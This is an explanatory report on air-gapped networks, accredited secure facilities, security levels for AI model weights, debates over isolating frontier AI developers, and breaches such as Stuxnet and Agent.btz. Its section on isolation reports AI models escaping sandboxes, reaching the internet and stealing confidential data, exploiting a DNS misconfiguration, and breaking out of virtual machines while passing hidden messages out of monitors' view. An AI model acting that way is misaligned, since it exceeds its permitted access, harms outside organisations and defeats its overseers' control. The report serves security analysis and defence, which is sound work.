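# Air-gapped computing and secure facilities: what they cost, how they have been breached, and when they are worth it for frontier AI

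## Air gaps and accredited secure facilities

An air-gapped computer network has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building accredited for handling the US government's most sensitive intelligence. Governments have used both for decades to keep secrets from foreign spies. Those spies may now want the most capable AI models just as much, and people who work on AI security disagree about whether the companies that train these models should isolate them in the same way.

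Air gaps and SCIFs are independent measures, since the first describes a network and the second a place. An air-gapped network can run in an ordinary office, and a SCIF can hold computers connected to many other buildings.

### What counts as an air gap

In the usual technical definition, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is not automated, so that data crosses only by hand. The glossary entry *air gap* gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk between them. The definition does not mention radio, and in October 2022 Ben Wilson proposed adding "or wirelessly" on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which writes rules for the certificates that identify websites. Josefowitz (2022) quotes the proposal in his reply, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*.

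Data still crosses an air gap, but only when a person carries it. People have to bring software updates in and take results out.

Several arrangements look like air gaps but are not. A firewall, a device or program that blocks the traffic its rules forbid, sits on a live connection, so an attacker anywhere in the world can get through by exploiting a flaw in it or hiding inside permitted traffic. A network with no internet access of its own may still be linked to machines that have it. For example, a factory's control computers might be unable to open a web page but still send production figures to the office network, so an attacker could break into the office network and reach the factory from there. A machine that is merely offline, such as a laptop with its wireless switched off, is not air-gapped either, because its owner can reconnect it at any time, whereas an air gap is a standing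 arrangement that somebody enforces.

Vendors use the term even more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical air gaps", which separate systems on one network by means such as encryption and access rules. Those systems are still connected, so this is not an air gap by the definition used here. TechTarget also lists two machines on the same rack but on separate networks, which can be air-gapped from each other.

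Some engineers think the idea of an air gap is misleading. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that every industrial control system has some link to the outside, whether a network connection, a serial line or a USB drive carried by hand, and that operators should give up the "air gap myth". The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the article counts a hand-carried drive as a connection and the standard definition does not. "Every" seems too strong as a claim about what engineers can build, but the article is harder to dismiss as a warning about what operators believe they have built, because someone may have added an outside connection after the network diagram was drawn.

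### What makes a room a SCIF

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that the US government divides into compartments, so that even someone with a high clearance sees only the compartments officials have briefed them into. The rules for where it may go are in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in May 2010. The directive allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) that has already been accredited.

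The head of an intelligence agency may accredit a SCIF or delegate that power to a single Accrediting Official. If this official wants to depart from the uniform requirements, he must request a waiver in writing, and the directive forbids him to grant it himself. An agency needs a waiver to exceed the standard as well as to fall short of it. This is probably because agencies must share any SCIF accredited without a waiver with one another, which works only if they all build to the same standard.

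The National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes construction requirements for these rooms in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The basic wall has three layers of 5/8-inch wallboard, one outside and two inside with staggered seams, around sound-deadening fill, and is sealed where it meets the slab. If classified material is left out overnight and the room is not inside a guarded compound or controlled building, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood. The room has one primary door, with an approved combination lock, and all perimeter doors close automatically and have alarms. Windows should be few and must not open, and any duct larger than 96 square inches generally needs bars or a grille so that nobody can crawl through.

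These barriers are meant to delay intruders until guards arrive, and would not hold off a determined team with power tools for long. For SCIFs abroad, the specification calls for reinforced walls that resist forced entry for five minutes. Inside the United States, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if material is left in the open and the room has no outer layer of security.

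Only some SCIFs have radio shielding. Under the 2021 specification, builders install it when a specialist in TEMPEST (the study of signals that equipment gives off unintentionally) directs them to, which depends on the equipment inside and the distance to the edge of the controlled area. Popular accounts suggest more uniform protection. For example, *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), a short guide by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio waves, and as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping.

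Personal electronic devices are generally not allowed inside. Fisher lists their absence, along with the odd locks and heavy doors, among the few things a newcomer would notice. The specification's chapter on portable devices does allow approved uses. Visitors face tighter control the closer they get to stored secrets. In the most restricted kind of area inside a SCIF, staff must first put away everything the visitor has not been briefed on, and a fully briefed person must then watch the visitor the whole time.

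That last rule is one of several that require separation. A SCIF can contain smaller "compartmented areas" for viewing material on a screen, discussing it or storing it, each with its own limits. Pipes and cables serving the rest of the building may not run through the SCIF unless the Accrediting Official approves a safeguard. A SCIF can also hold unclassified telephones and computers, but a separate chapter governs them and their cabling because an ordinary telephone line next to a classified computer could leak classified information.

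The standard is changing. Fisher reports a January 2025 memorandum that gave every SCIF until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. A property broker's notice to its clients, Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), reports that a memorandum of May 4, 2026 withdrew the compliance plans contractors had built around that date, left the 2021 version in force and announced a revision. The Information Security Oversight Office's official *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) show contractors still waiting for a new version of the underlying standard in March 2026. This later evidence counts against *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), which described the revision as already done, with radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors.

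SCIFs are not rare, but they are hard for a company to get. Fisher counts more than ten thousand secure areas in private firms, including rooms for ordinary military secrets, which are more common and have less strict requirements. A SCIF costs about $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, and the contractors in the March 2026 minutes complained that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. Harper's *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs because many firms with useful technology have no accredited room to work in. A company that borrows one still needs its own clearance to work on a classified contract, and designated staff need theirs, according to Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified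 Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026).

ICD 705 covers facilities that handle SCI, and a private company's model is not SCI unless the government designates it as such. An AI developer can copy the published requirements for walls, locks and phones, but it cannot get the accreditation on its own, so it would lack the outside official who inspects the work and can reject it.

### Isolated networks that are not small

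Some isolated networks are a few machines in a locked room. Governments also run classified networks across many sites, because intelligence and military plans have to reach people elsewhere to be useful. The best known is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which the US military uses for information classified up to Secret.

Computers on such a network cannot exchange ordinary traffic with computers on the internet, but its sites still have to reach one another over long distances. Equipment at each site encrypts everything before it leaves, and only equipment with the right keys at another site can decrypt it. The cables in between may also carry other people's traffic. By the strict definition, this is isolation by encryption rather than an air gap, though people often call it one.

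The March 2026 minutes show how far such a network can spread. A contractors' representative told the committee that contractors increasingly use portable "flyaway kits" to reach SIPRNet from their homes. He wanted permission for them to use the kits inside accredited company buildings instead, where their employers could supervise them. An official at the same meeting said that industry had about 4,550 active classified information systems, on SIPRNet or otherwise, and that inspectors were giving priority to SIPRNet circuits that had not reached an acceptable risk rating within two years. Strangers cannot reach SIPRNet from a web browser, but many people are authorized to use it, and every site, terminal and kit is a place where one of them could make a mistake or do harm.

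### Way in, action, way out

An attacker who wants to steal data from a computer system generally needs three things:

- a **way in**, by which he or his software reaches the system;
- an **action** inside, such as finding the right files and copying them;
- a **way out**, by which the copy reaches him.

An attacker who wants to wreck a machine or corrupt a file only has to get into the system and act, without getting any data back out.

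An air gap prevents attackers from logging in remotely or sending stolen files out over the internet. They also cannot watch what happens and adjust, so any software they get inside has to work without their guidance. They can still get in through a USB drive that an employee plugs in, a component that somebody altered before delivery, or the employee himself. Files can still leave physically, since people can often carry out whatever they can carry in.

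An air gap does not stop hostile software or a hostile person from acting once inside. That takes other measures, such as limits on what each user may open and records of what each user did. An air gap is therefore a weaker defense against sabotage than against theft, because a saboteur only has to get in, while a thief must also get the data out.

Some attackers need even less. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers, distinguishes active attacks, which try to alter a system or affect its operation, from passive ones, which only try to learn from it. A spy who picks up signals that a screen or cable gives off by accident is carrying out a passive attack. He doesn't have to get into the system or do anything inside it, because the signals carry the information out. The glossary also separates attacks from outside the security perimeter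 from those by insiders, who misuse genuine access and so don't need to find a way in.

### Model weights and the time they take to leave

For AI, the main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training a leading model takes a very large amount of computing, but anyone who copies the resulting files has the model. In 2024 Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts defenses into five security levels by the attackers they should probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state intelligence services. SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable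 states. A developer's level depends on what its defenses as a whole would stop, so installing an air gap or building to ICD 705 does not by itself achieve any level.

Weights differ from most secrets in their size, and size affects the way out. The time a thief needs is

time = size / rate

with the size in bits and the rate in bits per second. Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That makes 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. (At two bytes per weight every time below doubles.)

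| Sustained rate out | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | about 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | about 250 years |

By comparison, a page of text, at roughly 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would leak in 24 seconds over the slowest channel in the table. SCIFs were designed to protect documents and conversations, which even a tiny leak can expose in full. For the weights of a large model, a tiny leak may not matter if somebody finds it within a few decades.

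Slow channels give only limited protection. A thief who can use several at once adds their rates together, and one who can compress the weights has less to move. A thief could also carry data out on a terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, in which case the formula gives only the time needed to copy it. Slow transfer also protects only large files. A developer's training methods might help a rival nearly as much as the weights, and they could fit on a few pages that take 24 seconds each to send.

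## Four positions on isolating frontier AI

People who argue about isolating frontier AI mostly agree that a determined state could probably steal a leading model today. They disagree about how much of a company should sit behind an air gap, and when. Some would put training, weights and researchers there as soon as possible. Others would build the ability to isolate now but use it later. A third group would isolate only the weights and the riskiest work, and a fourth would leave companies connected because they think the drawbacks of full isolation outweigh its benefits. These groups overlap, and one of the main writers on the subject belongs partly to two of them.

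### Isolate everything now

The case for isolating everything now is mainly about timing. Lisa Thiergart gave most of the premises in her 2025 conference talk *Security*, but she did not conclude that everything should be isolated now. She thought it possible that AI with human-level intelligence was less than two years away. She informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Those levels are well short of what a developer would need to stop a state that made it a priority. Some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

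A developer cannot take stolen weights back. The thief can strip out the safety training and use the model indefinitely, and a later security upgrade protects only what the thief hasn't already copied. Waiting to build a secure facility is therefore risky if a dangerous model may exist before anyone can finish one.

Researchers would also work behind the boundary, because they know how the company trains its models. Thiergart calls this knowledge "algorithmic secrets" and considers it much harder to protect than weights, since a valuable secret can fit in a couple of lines of code.

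She also worries that if AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, progress could become so fast that a country whose leading project is sabotaged never catches up. Sabotage would matter even if China already had models as good as America's and no reason to steal any. The model may also act as a hostile insider, by copying itself out of the data center or taking control of it. Thiergart doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment would give people more time. The worry about hostile models has looked less speculative since the summer of 2026. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted software), reached the internet and stole confidential information from another company.

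Thiergart said that reaching SL5 could involve steps toward air-gapping. But she said that compartments as strict as the government's would reduce productivity too much to be workable, and that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centers. Anyone who wants full isolation now has to believe that these drawbacks are bearable or that the danger justifies them.

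Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the best-resourced state operations. A developer that wanted to isolate itself this year would have to settle for a weaker facility.

### Build the capability now and switch it on later

Nevo, who led the RAND report that defined the security levels, wants the United States to develop everything SL5 requires without necessarily deploying all of it. He calls this "optionality". The tools would be ready if a model turned out to be strategically important, and until then developers could keep working much as they do now. He thinks building the option does not in itself slow AI development, so it should be easier to accept than isolating models now.

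His program would take two to three years and cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. It would start with a feasibility study and then small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't do the main training. In an emergency, these could also house a model if its developer discovers after training that securing it is critical. Full-scale data centers would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners.

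The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads, has a similar plan with a deadline. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe its mission as giving frontier developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which they could activate within six months of deciding to. The group has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from the AI companies. Its draft standard begins with work such as building facilities and procuring hardware, because that work takes years.

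The plan depends on somebody deciding to switch on SL5 in time. Six months is a long wait if a model proves dangerous in its first week of testing, and the switch can't protect weights or methods that a spy stole the year before. Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is no preparation, in which case a developer that saw the danger would need years instead of months.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not prepare enough by themselves. First, much of the harm falls on outsiders. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer loses no profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

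Nevo cites companies' public commitments as evidence. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Public commitments are an imperfect guide to practice, and Thiergart estimated that companies' actual security was a little higher. But the incentives Nevo describes are plausible, and they explain why he looks to the government to pay for and coordinate the work.

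Events in 2026 complicate his argument somewhat. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar change, so two close rivals both took a costly step. But they did so after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and the companies had suffered some of the harm themselves through bad publicity. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might bring no such publicity.

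### Isolate only the weights or the riskiest work

If most of the danger comes from a few systems, a developer can isolate those and leave everyone else connected, because few of the employees who use a model need to be able to copy it. Nevo's proposal leans towards this approach for access to the weights. He suggests air-gapped networks for "the most flexible types of access to highly sensitive materials", roughly meaning access that lets a person do almost anything with them. Others could work through vetted software interfaces, with limits on how much data can pass.

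In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would isolate an activity, the training of its frontier models, from the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models still get browsers and coding tools but practice on an "offline world" of stored web pages. The company plans to continue until its safeguards improve enough to justify broader access, but has not said what would count as enough. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already started separating higher-risk computing jobs from the internet in August, and had tightened its networks so that a break-in to one job would not automatically give access to the others.

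These measures are mainly meant to keep the model in. OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. A spy who takes over a researcher's computer might therefore still reach whatever that researcher can. Because the model can be offline while staff use a fairly ordinary corporate network, this approach costs much less than full isolation, but it is also weaker evidence about keeping thieves out.

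Even this much isolation makes tests less realistic. OpenAI says models don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluation. But Insurance Journal reported that the industry was debating whether to give models internet access during security tests, which would show more about how they behave online but put real companies at risk. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet?*, a French article based on reporting by *The Verge*, concludes that strict isolation is technically possible but deprives researchers of some of what they are testing for. Researchers can't easily learn how an agent treats live servers, real login systems and other agents if it never encounters them.

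### Leave the company connected

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that cutting AI data centers off from the internet is worth it. He told *Fortune* in October 2026, in remarks Clubic quotes in French, that research teams would practically have to work inside the data centers, whether in Iowa or elsewhere in the world. Infocom reports that he also questioned whether the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

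His point about Iowa applies most strongly to a strict air gap. A developer could instead connect a few secure offices to the data center through encrypted links, as the US military does with SIPRNet. Researchers would still have to come to a guarded office, which is inconvenient, but they wouldn't have to move to Iowa. The developer would have to defend each additional office as well.

The part about acting alone is harder to answer, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose four companies have equally good models and a foreign service has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance that it gets at least one is

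1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94 percent.

If one company isolates itself and cuts its own risk of theft to 5 percent, the service still gets at least one model about 88 percent of the time. If all four do it, that falls to about 19 percent. A company that isolates alone therefore pays the full cost and barely changes what the foreign state gets. This argument against isolating alone is much weaker for a company whose model is far ahead of the others. It doesn't apply to sabotage, because protection against sabotage benefits a developer whatever its rivals do.

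People who run these systems also object that disconnecting them takes more work than "just unplug it" suggests. Infocom relays posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who complained in September that nearly everything he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to disconnect the models. He explained that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which it happens. OpenAI still managed to disconnect its models within weeks by building a substitute internet for them, but nobody has built a substitute for everything the researchers use.

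Some sceptics on AI forums go further. One, who used to work in formal computer security, argued that the measures needed to stop a top-priority state operation would basically shut a developer down, and that a competitor that skipped them would then take the lead. He recalled telling organizations what their stated goals required, after which they refused, installed something far weaker and called it equivalent. He would rather prepare for the consequences of theft, but he doubted that companies would do that either, since they would have to admit that their defenses were likely to fail.

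### The questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about whether isolation keeps states out or only makes them take another route. Nevo reproduces RAND's list of ways to attack an AI developer, which includes bribery, sending a spy to apply for a job, tampering with equipment, armed break-ins and digital access to air-gapped networks. Supporters of isolation can accept that all of these are possible and still argue that isolation helps, because most of them put people at risk of arrest and can't be tried quickly against many companies.

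Sceptics reply that states have plenty of people. RAND describes a top-priority operation as roughly 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In the forum exchange, a supporter of SL5 took SL5 to mean that such an operation would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. The former security worker answered that no known measures could achieve this for a file that people use every day.

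How much money and time isolation would take is also uncertain. Nevo puts the full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars, which a government or a very large company could afford. Time may be the bigger obstacle for companies in a race. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later stopped frontier training from September 20 to October 1 to secure them further. Those delays came from partial measures, so full isolation would presumably cause longer ones. But they also include emergency pauses and one-time engineering, so they are a poor guide to how much an air gap would slow research permanently.

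An isolated model is useless unless people can send it requests and get answers back, so data must be able to cross the boundary safely. Thiergart lists it as an open problem whether a developer could keep running its models for users at SL5 at all. OpenAI's experience suggests that small mistakes matter. The September pause began because a model had found a way out of its offline environment through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then set teams of its own AI agents to look for more holes. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), the company reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways to break out of virtual machines, the software compartments meant to hold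 them, and hidden ways to pass messages to one another. OpenAI was testing its own defenses, and its finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

Whether partial isolation gives most of the protection depends on what a developer most wants to protect. Isolating the weights does little to protect a training method that a researcher has written up on a connected laptop. Isolating the weights may therefore be enough for someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse one particular model, but anyone worried about a rival state catching up in research will also want to put the researchers behind the boundary, which is the expensive part.

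Finally, they differ on how much harm a theft would do. Thiergart lists the lost investment, the removal of safeguards and the loss of control over who uses the model. The harm is smaller if the thief's own models are nearly as good or if a better model makes the stolen one obsolete within months. It could be much larger if the stolen model can speed up the thief's research, because those gains may last after the model is out of date.

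### What past breaches can and cannot show

Spies have attacked isolated networks and secure buildings for decades, but the public record of those attacks is of limited use even for the first of these questions, because it contains only breaches that somebody discovered and disclosed. Nobody publishes the number of isolated networks that were never breached, so we can't calculate how often such networks are breached.

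The rate one would want is

breaches per network per year = breaches / (networks × years).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public record held 20 breaches over 20 years. If there were 100 isolated networks in the world, the chance of a breach would be 1 percent per network per year. With 10,000 networks, it would be 0.01 percent. If only one breach in ten became public, both figures would be ten times higher. The same 20 cases could therefore fit any rate from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, a thousandfold range, so isolation could look excellent or poor depending on the assumptions.

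Partial counts don't solve this. The official tally of classified systems in US industry, for example, covers one country's contractors and doesn't show how many systems were breached. Governments may know much more than they publish. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to share threat reports with AI companies and to speed up clearances so company staff can read them. That might give developers a better basis for the decision than outsiders have.

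Even a reliable breach rate for isolated networks would be hard to compare with the rate for connected ones. Governments isolate the secrets that foreign intelligence services most want, so isolated networks probably attract more skilled and patient attackers. Isolated networks could be breached as often as connected ones and still keep those secrets much safer than they would have been online.

A documented breach can prove that a particular route works, and it often reveals who used the route and how long it stayed open. Such proof refutes the claim that an air gap makes theft or sabotage impossible. Developers can also learn from a breach which other defenses an air gap needs, such as checks on staff or delivered equipment.

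## Malware carried in on removable media

The best-documented way across an air gap is a USB drive. An attacker hides malware (hostile software) on a drive or laptop, and someone with permission to enter carries it inside, often unknowingly. The two most famous cases, both from the late 2000s, are Stuxnet, which attacked an Iranian nuclear plant, and Agent.btz, which spread through the US military's classified networks.

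### Stuxnet at Natanz

In the 2000s, Iran built a plant near Natanz to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin about 63,000 times a minute. Pipes connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on an old European design and often broke. Small industrial computers made by Siemens, called controllers, operated the valves and motors and were not connected to the internet.

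In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner found two different attacks in Stuxnet's code. A version from 2007 closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out, which raised the pressure and strained the rotors. During the attack, it showed the operators a repeating 21-second loop of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that this version targeted only six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The institute, a Washington think tank, couldn't say why, but noted that such an attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

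A version from 2009 changed the speed of the rotors instead. It ran them about a third too fast for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. An IR-1 rotor vibrates at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through them. This version was much cruder, and Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotors changing speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

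Langner doesn't believe the attackers wanted to destroy the plant outright. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced them all. Slow, unexplained breakages wore out the machines and made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding the attack.

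Stuxnet didn't need to send any data out of Natanz to work. The attackers ran servers on the internet that could update it on connected computers. But the *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the US security company Symantec, concludes that the target computers probably couldn't reach those servers, so the attackers built everything the sabotage required into the program. Iran blocked traffic to the servers in August 2010, but this didn't stop the copies already inside.

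The air gap made the attack harder to prepare because the attackers couldn't steer Stuxnet once it was inside. Langner infers that they tested Stuxnet on their own working cascade, filled with real uranium gas, and that they knew the plant in extraordinary detail. The attack was still risky. Iran later changed the layout of its cascades, which would have made the 2007 version useless, and the attackers had no technical means of calling the attack off once Stuxnet had infected a controller.

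Anyone trying to sabotage an isolated AI developer would face a similar problem. Researchers change their training code constantly, so an attack prepared months earlier might fail or be detected. Power and cooling equipment changes much less often. Langner warns that most industrial sites use standard products from a handful of vendors, so an attacker who has studied one power plant already knows much about the next. The same is probably true of data centers.

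### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet took out about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which is based on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692.

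Some of the centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the IAEA told the analysts that ordinary failures could reach 10 percent a year, or roughly 430 in six months at a plant of that size. Warrick (2011) reported in the *Washington Post* that the agency's cameras recorded workers removing more than 10 percent of about 9,000 centrifuges over six months. That is at least 900, about twice the number expected from ordinary wear, so Stuxnet may have accounted for only half of the 1,000 centrifuges it is famous for destroying.

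One sequence in the code returns the motors to 1,064 revolutions a second, almost exactly the IR-1's rated speed, which is strong evidence that the attackers were aiming at that machine. The evidence that the attack succeeded is weaker. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control devices Stuxnet looked for. They also calculated that 15 minutes might be too short for the rotors to reach the top speed the code commanded, though the speeds they did reach might have broken them anyway. A bad batch of parts could have caused the same losses, but it would not explain why those centrifuges ran for months before failing.

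In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic agency said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had used software to create problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Both men had reasons to play down the damage.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's program differ as well. Langner puts it at two years, while admitting that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The Institute for Science and International Security said in a February 2011 draft report, quoted by the news digest Daily Alert, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Production rose in the winter when the centrifuges were breaking. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a plant can fall behind its plans and still produce more than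 it did the year before.

### How Stuxnet came to light

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported malware that spread through USB drives. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. The 2007 version had been circulating for about two and a half years before the June report. Someone had uploaded a copy in 2007 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus programs, but researchers recognized it only about six years later, using what they had learned from the newer version.

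The 2009 version was easier to catch because it spread by itself. It copied itself between computers on the same network and onto USB drives, partly by exploiting Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Langner thinks contractors carried it on their own computers to clients other than Natanz, whose networks then passed it on through private connections between offices. He says the popular story that it escaped from Natanz onto the internet through a programming error can't be right, because an infected controller held nothing that could infect a laptop.

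The attackers may have been unable to steer the malware to the right computer, in which case they had to let it copy itself widely and hope that somebody would take a copy inside. Every extra copy gave antivirus companies another chance to find the malware.

### Who carried it in

There are two competing accounts of how the malware was delivered. One is based on evidence in the malware itself. Every copy of the 2009 version logged the computers it had passed through. Using the logs from 3,280 samples, Symantec researchers traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 in five organizations with a presence in Iran.

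*Stuxnet* (2014), by researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, names the five companies. Four built automation systems for industry: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The last was probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed the IR-1. Such companies were good targets because they worked with the kind of equipment used at Natanz but were much less well guarded than Natanz itself. Langner thinks contractors' staff carried infected laptops and drives into the plant and plugged them in without anybody stopping them.

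The logs show where the malware started, but the last step, from a contractor into Natanz, is a reasonable inference. Not every step needed a USB drive. The earliest infection came about 12 hours after the programmers finished that version of the malware, which Kaspersky thinks is too soon for anyone to have delivered a drive. Symantec cautions that wrongly set computer clocks could have distorted such times. But even if the attackers got into the first company over the internet, they would still have needed a drive or a laptop to reach offline machines.

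The other account comes from journalists. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, smuggled Stuxnet into Natanz as part of an American and Israeli operation. According to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, the reporters believed at the time he was an Iranian mechanic working for a front company.

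In January 2024 *de Volkskrant* corrected this and named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that *de Volkskrant* investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people involved, 19 of them from the Dutch security service.

Many sources cover this story, but summaries of it disagree about basic facts. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) says that van Sabben installed equipment containing the malware in 2007, while NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* gives the year as 2008. DutchNews says he died in a motorcycle crash two years after the sabotage, but the security news site OODA Loop says he died only weeks after it.

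OODA Loop also reports that he put the malware on a water pump, and that it is unclear whether he knew what he was installing. This is hard to reconcile with the technical evidence. Langner concluded that the 2007 version had to arrive on a computer or in an infected configuration file, so a pump could have delivered it only if one of those came with it.

Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged taking part in the operation. In the Netherlands, people argued mainly about whether the intelligence services had known what they were helping with and whether they had told ministers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted independently.

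Both accounts may be true, because an agent could have brought in the 2007 version by hand and contractors could have unwittingly carried in the 2009 version. Langner suggested something like this years before van Sabben was named. He noticed that the attackers added self-copying in 2009 and guessed that they had lost direct access to the people or equipment they had used before. If the two accounts do concern different versions, the contractors matter more for the known damage, since the centrifuges that inspectors saw Iran replace broke after the 2009 version had begun to spread.

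### Agent.btz and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2008, US military staff found a worm (malware that copies itself from computer to computer) on both classified and unclassified networks. In the official account, published in *Foreign Affairs* two years later, then Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn wrote that someone had put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm then copied itself onto a network of Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. Lynn said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

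The military spent nearly 14 months removing the worm, in an effort it called Operation Buckshot Yankee. It banned USB drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010. The work was difficult partly because commanders didn't know what was on their network. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers it had and how they were set up, and he waited more than a month for an answer.

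The episode also helped bring about US Cyber Command, which put defending military networks and attacking those of others under one headquarters. The Pentagon was already considering such a merger before November 2008, so the worm probably sped up the decision more than it caused it.

In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, a post on *Wired*'s Danger Room blog, Shachtman (2010) reported that several of the people who cleaned up the Agent.btz worm doubted that spies had sent it. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had put in its lowest risk category, and Shachtman asked why an intelligence agency would launch such a feeble attack. One officer said that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that months of forensic work had never settled who was responsible this time.

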